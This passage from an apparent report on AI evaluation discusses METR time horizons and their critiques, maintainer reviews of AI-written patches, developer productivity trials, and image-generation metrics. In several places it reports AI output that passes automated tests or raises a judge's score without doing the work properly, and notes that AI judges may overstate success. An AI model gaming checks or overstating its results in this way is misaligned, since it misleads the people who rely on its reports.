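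METR encountered an error of this kind in its original study when, as a check, it computed horizons from SWE-bench Verified using other researchers' time estimates. The resulting doubling time was under three months. Those estimates left out the time a programmer needs to become familiar with the code, which shortens short tasks by a much larger fraction than long ones. The tasks therefore appear to span a wider range of lengths, and horizons appear to grow faster. METR suspects that this explains at least part of the difference from its main estimate. The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon, but it still depends on timing short and long tasks in the same way.

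### Between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$ that can bend but can't turn downwards:

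$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Model $j$ has ability $\alpha_j$, while the slope $\beta$ and the curve $f$ are the same for all models. If $f$ is a straight line, this becomes METR's formula with a single slope shared by all models. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for tasks in the same family being similar.

In the fitted curve, a task's difficulty for models rises steadily with the time it takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In this suite, extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

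To check that the bend wasn't due to chance in the sample, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Both new versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. The advantage comes mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the critique hardly changes the recent part of the series.

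It also leaves the overall trend in place. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ alone, rescaled to fit METR's chart, and the rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2=0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than the new horizons do. METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so a bend in one range of lengths barely affects its estimate of ability. The error comes from converting that ability into minutes. METR's chart is therefore a better record of how much models have improved than of how long a task GPT-4 could do.

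The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours. Difficulty might not keep rising steadily beyond that, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten again or become steeper. If it did, a straight-line fit would not predict the change, and doubling the length of task a model can complete could be much easier or much harder at the scale of weeks than at the scale of hours.

### Whether month-long tasks exist

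METR wants each task to be a coherent unit of work. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra argues that most very long projects can partly be split up this way, and that the time horizon may not mean much once it reaches several weeks.

She argues that longer tasks are easier to divide among people. Nobody can usefully split up an hour of debugging, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game, about eight hours' work, has parts, but they keep affecting each other, so one person will probably finish it fastest. On a month-long project, a team can write a design document, give the checkout page to one person and inventory to another, and finish sooner than anyone working alone. Teams nearly always divide projects that take years of labour. On this view there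 are few true year-long tasks, although a mathematician's year on one hard conjecture might be an example.

If that is right, an agent that consistently completes 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and written records would replace any individual's memory of the whole project. A one-year horizon would then indicate little more about an agent's abilities than a two-week horizon. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people do better when they understand the larger aim, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which wouldn't grow merely because a project had more separable parts.

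Some evidence already supports her view. By March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. But these jobs had unusually precise specifications, so the agents may have succeeded as much because the target was clear as because the work was easy to divide. The November figure also falls well short of her condition. A working week is about 40 hours, and with the slope from the worked example, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only about eight hours.

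### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less information and often write the code in one go.

A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR's testers come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that person's work. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR's study of other domains found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons.

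The tasks are tidier than most work, even within software. METR rates them on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore still far from able to automate an eight-hour job, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score.

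The chart also leaves out some of the strongest models, because METR tests only the models it has time for. In the spring of 2026, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

How far a horizon overstates performance in real work is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam did not have measured horizons for those models and inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, so the multiples depend on the accuracy of that conversion. Given METR's own caveats, a gap in this direction is still to be expected.

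## Checking whether a coding score means usable work

Code can pass every test and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Researchers have studied how often this happens by asking project maintainers to review AI-written patches, timing programmers with and without AI, and counting how often agents finish the tasks people give them at work.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge (accept) into a project's main code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the other two on the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's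 tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

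After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have merged about four in ten of the passing patches, or nearly six in ten after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as roughly half not being merged.

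For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor (e.g. long-winded or out of line with the project's conventions). The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches that passed the tests also failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. A merge rate alone would not show this progress. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Claude models.

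The evidence that merge rates are also rising more slowly than test scores is much weaker. METR estimates a difference of 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which provides no evidence of a slower rise.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that agents can't meet maintainers' standards, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the projects' automatic checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

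METR also counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review failed patches on 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a good patch on only one of them. Correcting for this estimated error rate barely changed METR's results. However, a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a rate several times higher, and OpenAI found overly narrow tests far more often in its audit of hard tasks.

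The human fixes in this sample changed only about 17 lines on average. In an earlier, smaller study of 18 tasks, METR's *Research Update* (2025), the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of those tasks, but METR's staff, who did the reviewing themselves, concluded that the tests overstated its ability.

The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, covers later models in its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria for each task. A solution earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it fails an essential one, so the scores are not merge rates. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The older Claude Opus 5 had already reached 97.0% on SWE-bench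 Verified.

Stricter criteria and larger tasks also separate models that had scored similarly. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the previous version of FrontierCode and by 19 on the new one. Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents still need work, but its results fit METR's finding that passing tests is the easier standard.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

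Reviewers judge the finished patch, not the time a programmer spends writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes. A randomised trial can include that time. In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) notes that the same developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

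That result is now out of date. It applies to programmers who knew their projects well and used the tools of early 2025, when the best models could resolve at most about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

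METR doesn't trust these numbers, because by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made such refusals more likely.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 20 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the other six tasks to the trial, the measured saving is zero.

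Agents also made the timing unreliable. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to report how long the first task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of them.

METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data, filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values, and found a speedup of about 20%, which is not meant as a best guess. METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop people from holding back tasks but would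 probably drive away more developers who rely on AI.

Even a large speedup in coding can have a modest effect on the whole job. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of software development. If AI doubled the speed of that part and left the rest alone, development would take 12.5–17.5% less time.

### What happens to the tasks researchers delegate

*Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of coding agents without requiring anyone to give up AI. An AI system estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

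EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports newer figures that the company published in November. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

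OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The success rate will go up as people learn what agents are good at, but down as they try more ambitious tasks. There is evidence that Codex users generally are becoming more ambitious. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

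In the six months before the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unaided successes leaves out most of the long tasks that agents completed. An AI system judged success in these figures, and its judgement doesn't guarantee good work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

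### Naam's ratios

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, bases his sceptical comparison on internal records of this kind. He had already argued against expectations of runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google each compare the 80% horizon he infers for a model from the Epoch Capabilities Index with the 80% horizon for the same model in the company's own records.

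Naam also compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with the 26.7-hour horizon he infers for the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published rates lead to a similar number. If we place the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates, we get these horizons:

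| OpenAI's internal tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.8 hours | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, if 15% of tasks were impossible | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| October, if 30% of tasks were impossible | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

These figures are rough because two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% horizons are far below the data's two-hour minimum. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The first two rows of the table also show little growth in the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend.

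Measuring at 80% rather than 50% also makes the gap look larger. If Naam's same-model ratio of 33 rests on the same 12 minutes, it implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80%. With the slope from the earlier worked example, that corresponds to about 33 hours at 50%, which is 15 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

One reply to Naam is that some of the tasks in the companies' records were impossible. METR designs its tasks so that a skilled person can finish them, but a researcher may ask for something that rests on a mistaken assumption or needs access the agent doesn't have. Such requests fail however short they are, which lowers an 80% horizon most. The last two rows of the table correct for this by dividing the success rates by the share of tasks assumed to be possible. The ratio of 33 would fall to about 16 if 15% of tasks were impossible, and to about 7 if 30% were. The true share is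 unknown, but it can't be above 21% for monitoring training runs, since agents succeeded on 79% of those tasks. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but there would have to be implausibly many to explain all of it.

Critics also question the use of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and doesn't measure task length. As a rough check, if the week-long tasks that Faisal reports from METR's November update mark a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours, well below the 26.7 hours that Naam infers for the best model. The index may therefore inflate the ratio of 133 about threefold. The index doesn't explain the ratio of 33, because 8 hours is still 40 times 12 minutes.

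The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published their records. Such a lead can't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own records. It could explain some of the difference between 33 and 133, but so could the index, and the two explanations overlap.

Evidence on the size of Anthropic's lead is mixed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the rate of progress on the index roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and that Anthropic is now improving faster. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, considers GPT-6.2 not far behind Claude Opus 5.5. If that is right, a very large difference in everyday results would be surprising. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and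 the objection is hard to test without them.

Much of the same-model gap probably comes from the work itself, which is messier than METR's tasks and often depends on unstated knowledge of the project. In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

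## Scoring images automatically

Scoring an image automatically requires a second model that turns the image into something countable, such as a list of features, a set of detected objects or answers to questions. Every such scorer fails to detect some faults, and it can become less accurate as image models change.

### Realism

The Inception Score, from 2016, uses a neural network called Inception that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. A set of generated pictures scores well if the network confidently assigns each picture to one category and the whole set covers many categories. The score doesn't compare the generated pictures with real ones. A model that repeatedly generated the same convincing picture for each category would score very well.

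Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2017, compares the generated pictures with real ones. The same network turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. For each set of pictures, the evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ of these lists and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, the distance is

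$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. If each picture had only one number, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula would shrink to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. Suppose the real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The distance is $1^2+0.5^2=1.25$. Most of it comes from pictures that are wrong on average, and the remaining 0.25 comes from too little variety. A model with the right mean that drew the same picture every time would have a distance of 1.

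*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) points out that FID takes no account of the prompt. If an evaluator shuffled a model's pictures among its prompts, so that a request for a bus got a picture of a cake, the FID would stay the same. FID also scores a whole set of pictures, so it can't identify a bad one. And it can get worse when a developer makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, because the setting that does this also reduces variety. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for testing image models, deals with this by plotting realism, variety and match to the prompt against one another.

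### Similarity between picture and prompt

CLIPScore, from 2021, does use the prompt. It relies on CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures to turn a text and an image into lists of numbers, $t$ and $v$, that point in similar directions when the two match. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by a constant:

$$\cos(t,v)=\frac{t\cdot v}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

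A single list of numbers summarises the whole sentence. That is enough to detect whether a picture shows a dog, but "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" contain the same words and get very similar lists. The same problem arises when a sentence specifies how many objects there are or where they are.

Ghosh and colleagues had people annotate 1,200 pictures and tuned a separate CLIPScore pass mark for each type of prompt. With these pass marks, CLIPScore agreed with people on 80% of pictures, compared with 88% agreement between two people. Overall agreement was this high because many of the prompts were easy. On prompts that specified how many objects to show, CLIPScore agreed with people 22 percentage points less often than a scorer that counted the objects.

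### Detecting the objects

GenEval tests image models on 553 prompts of six types, and a model draws four pictures for each prompt. An object detector, a network trained to find 80 kinds of everyday object in photographs, draws a box around each object it recognises. Software then counts the boxes or compares their positions. To check a colour, the software crops the picture to the object, greys out the background and has CLIP choose among the colour names. A picture passes only if it matches everything the prompt requested. GenEval averages the results within each type and then across the six types.

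The 0.61 that topped GenEval in 2023, before scores rose to about 0.90, came from a model called IF-XL. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, ran GenEval on a small open model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, whose results show where the gains came from:

| Type | Prompts | Example | IF-XL (2023) | FLUX.2-Klein-9B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a backpack | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 99 | a baseball bat and a fork | 0.74 | 0.96 |
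| Counting | 80 | three apples | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Colours | 94 | a black teddy bear | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Position | 100 | a toothbrush below a pizza | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Two objects, two colours | 100 | a white toilet and a red apple | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 553 | | 0.61 | 0.85 |

As with coding agents, extra attempts change the result. When Mun and colleagues generated 32 pictures per prompt and had another model choose the best, the overall score rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

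The detector limits what GenEval can test. It can count people but not the fingers on their hands, and it does worse on clip art than on photographs. GenEval still agreed with people on 83% of judgments about the 1,200 annotated pictures, close to the 88% rate at which people agreed with each other. But those pictures came from 2023 models and a collection of real images.

### Evaluator drift

Evaluator drift is the loss of accuracy of an automatic scorer as the models it scores change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, measured it by collecting 23,226 human judgments of GenEval pictures from eight models. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed for six of them, without any rewriting of the prompts:

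| Model | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Nano Banana | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The detector learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the picture as incorrect. The detector also mistook a toothbrush, correctly placed above a bus, for a bird.

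The errors hid a good deal of progress. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Nano Banana, the pass rate rose by 51 points in human ratings but by only 31 in GenEval's. The errors also changed the ranking. Nano Banana scored below both Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people rated it clearly above Bagel and level with Qwen-Image. Papers on new image models often report gains of two or three points on this benchmark, far less than the error.

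The size of the gap depends on the annotators and their instructions. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the annotators in the 2023 study passed 57% of pictures, 7 points more than GenEval did, while those in the 2025 study passed slightly fewer than GenEval. The widening of the gap within the 2025 study is better evidence, since that study evaluated all eight models in the same way.

Mun and colleagues audited the GenEval failures of their system, EPIC, which checks whether a picture meets each requirement and then edits or redraws it. GenEval failed 227 of EPIC's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) did what the prompt asked. Counting those as correct would raise EPIC's score from 90% to about 98%. The audit covers only one system, relies on an AI model's judgments, and leaves out the pictures that GenEval passed, some of which may have been wrong. Still, it fits the human study,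 in which people passed 96.7% of the pictures Nano Banana made from prompts expanded by a language model. GenEval was already saturated, but the detector's mistakes made it look as though models still had room to improve.

A detector with a larger vocabulary doesn't solve the problem by itself. The scorer in *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that accepts any object name and a language model that supplies related terms, such as "seabird" for "albatross". On 500 pictures, GenEval's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. SANEval's correlation was 0.22 when the average human ratings were rounded and 0.10 when they weren't, so it too is a poor guide to any single picture.

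### Asking questions about the picture

Most newer benchmarks replace the detector with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text. TIFA, from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with known answers. The vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right. In VQAScore, the model gets a single question, whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the probability it gives to "Yes".

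In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon and colleagues (2024) tested whether scorers put pictures with known errors in the right order. TIFA and similar methods did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on errors that image models had made naturally.

Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in Soft-TIFA, which asks one question per requirement and records the probability $p_i$ that the vision-language model gives to the right answer. The score for a picture with $N$ requirements is either the ordinary average of these probabilities or their geometric mean:

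$$\left(p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

One of the prompts is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which contains seven requirements. The model FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows. The judge gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 on five questions and almost zero on the two about numbers. The ordinary average is 0.71, which fairly summarizes how many parts are right. The geometric mean is 0.01, which better reflects that the picture as a whole is wrong.

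To compare scorers, Kamath and colleagues computed how often each one gives a randomly chosen correct picture a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. This test is probably easier than the one Saxon and colleagues used, because the correct pictures come mostly from short prompts and the wrong ones from long prompts. A scorer can therefore raise its figure just by giving lower scores to pictures from long prompts.

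Vision-language models also become less accurate judges as image models change. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with three versions of the judge, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore was accurate for image models older than the judge but less accurate for newer ones. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy, perhaps because a question about one object is still fairly easy to answer when the style of the picture is unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues also advise against closed judges such as GPT-4o, because the company that runs them can change or withdraw them, making old scores impossible to reproduce.

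A developer can also raise one of these scores without people noticing an improvement. On DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts, the EPIC method raised the average VQAScore of FLUX.2-Klein-9B from 0.856 to 0.896. Mun and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures from EPIC and four other methods, including the unaided model. People did not significantly prefer EPIC's pictures, either for quality or for match to the prompt.

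### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues released GenEval 2 in December 2025 to replace the original GenEval, which had become saturated. It tests compositionality, the ability to get several objects, their properties and their relations right together. A public bet in 2022 concerned the same ability. The 800 prompts combine 40 objects with 18 colours, materials and patterns, nine relations and the numbers two to seven. Each prompt has between three and ten requirements, with 100 prompts for each number of requirements. An example of a prompt with ten is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

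Human annotators found that the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, met 85.3% of the individual requirements but got only 35.8% of the pictures entirely right. Much of this difference arises because one missed requirement makes the whole picture wrong. Nano Banana met 84.4% of requirements and would have got 18% of ten-requirement pictures right if its errors were independent. It actually got 4%, so either crowded scenes make each requirement harder to meet or the longest prompts contain more of the difficult requirements. It was weakest on numbers and positions, each about 70% right, compared with 99% for drawing the right objects.

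GenEval 2 normally scores images with Soft-TIFA instead of human annotators. A Soft-TIFA score is not the percentage of pictures that are correct. Nano Banana scored 44.6, but people judged 31.0% of its pictures correct. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean gives partial credit, and its judge makes mistakes, especially about actions such as chasing, where it was much stricter than people. The scores are better for ranking models than for estimating how often a model's pictures will be correct.

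### GenOlympiad

GenOlympiad, which Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, makes individual demands harder instead of adding more of them. Its 801 prompts test nine abilities. The table gives an example and a strict score for each ability. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that met every demand. For the column marked "rewritten", the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the pictures.

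| Ability | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12 rhyming lines that end in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Counterfactuals | a football team celebrating its defeat | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols | a molecule drawn from its chemical code | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | the time difference between two countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
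| Physics | where water jets from different heights land | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Quantity and precision | exactly 35 objects | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Space and 3D | a scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Hidden calculation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Long-range consistency | the same clothes in every panel of a comic | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
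| Overall | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Each prompt has its own scoring program, which Claude Opus 5 wrote following human instructions. The program starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice with their top faces visible. A wrong answer to any of these sets the score to zero. It then moves on to the hard questions, about two per prompt.

For 557 of the prompts, the program first marks the evidence on the picture, a step Hu and colleagues call grounding. To check whether a compass needle points at the sun, for example, it extends the needle with a line and traces the sun's outline. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, then checks whether the line lies along the needle. If not, the program tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Once the marks are right, ordinary code tests whether the line crosses the outline, so the model doesn't have to judge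 whether the needle points at the sun.

On 117 hard questions, the vision-language model's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time with grounding. On a wider set of 365 questions, the full method agreed with people 95.3% of the time. In 13 of the 17 disagreements, people had passed a picture that the program failed, so the scores may be slightly too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash is unlikely to be biased towards the leading image model, which is also made by Google, because GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 each gave the same answer as Gemini in 96.7% of cases.

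Two choices affect the comparison between models. When grounding fails, the program drops the task from that model's average. This happens more often with weaker models, so if the dropped pictures were mostly wrong, those models' scores are too high. Hu and colleagues also used five models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, to identify and remove easy prompts, which could lower those five models' scores. GPT-Image-2.5, which was not among the five, scored 14.9, compared with 10.2 for GPT-Image-2, and some of that difference may come from the selection of prompts.

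The overall scores are fairly stable. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2, although its score on one of the nine abilities changed by 7 points. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1, effectively tying with GPT-Image-2.5. The best model with downloadable weights scored 3.5.

Having a language model rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain was on prompts that require a hidden calculation. For example, the language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and list them in the prompt, so the image model only has to draw them. GPT-Image-2.5 had scored low partly because it failed to work out what to draw. The quality of the rewriting also matters, since PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to rewrite prompts, raised the score only to 15.1. Evaluators should report any prompt rewriting, as they would report a coding agent's scaffold.

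GPT-6 Astra did better still because it writes code that draws the picture. A loop can place exactly 35 objects, arithmetic can make the dice add up to the right total, and a web browser can display text without misspelling it. These advantages help less with physics, where Astra scored 25.6, almost the same as GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts. Astra also had internet access, which may have helped with questions of fact.

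GPT-4.1 rated the pictures for beauty on a scale of 0 to 10. Astra scored 4.61, below the two best image models, GPT-Image-2.5 (5.51) and Nano Banana Pro (5.08), but about the same as Seedream 5.0 Pro (4.62) and well above the original Nano Banana (2.99).

### Quality and originality

A general-purpose model may rate the beauty of a picture differently from someone who works with pictures. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on ratings from 80 people from art academies. At least three of them reviewed each picture. The judge scores pictures generated from 1,000 prompts on 56 separate points, from anatomy to visual storytelling. Its ranking of image models closely matched the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.92.

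GPT Image 2 ranked first of 18 models, scoring 65.2 out of 100 on the English prompts. Even the best models scored below 44 on physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between objects. Li and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of the ranked models, but that model came fifth. The judge was trained on images from the models available at the time, so it needs the same checks for drift as any other scorer.

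### Choosing a metric

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the pictures resemble real ones, with similar variety? | FID | Ignores the prompt |
| Do they show the requested objects, colours and numbers? | GenEval 2 | Scores are not percentages of correct pictures |
| Can the model meet exact or calculated demands? | GenOlympiad | Mixes reasoning with drawing |
| Are the pictures well made and original? | Qwen-Image-Bench | A developer of one ranked model built the judge |
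| Which model do people prefer? | Human votes | Gives no reason for the preference |

The difficulty of the prompts also matters. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) used 48 detailed descriptions of real photographs and found Nano Banana Pro barely ahead of FLUX.2, by 84.8 to 82.3. On GenOlympiad, Nano Banana Pro scored nearly four times as high as FLUX.2 pro. Someone who wants pictures of ordinary scenes would learn more from the first result, and someone who needs accurate diagrams from the second.

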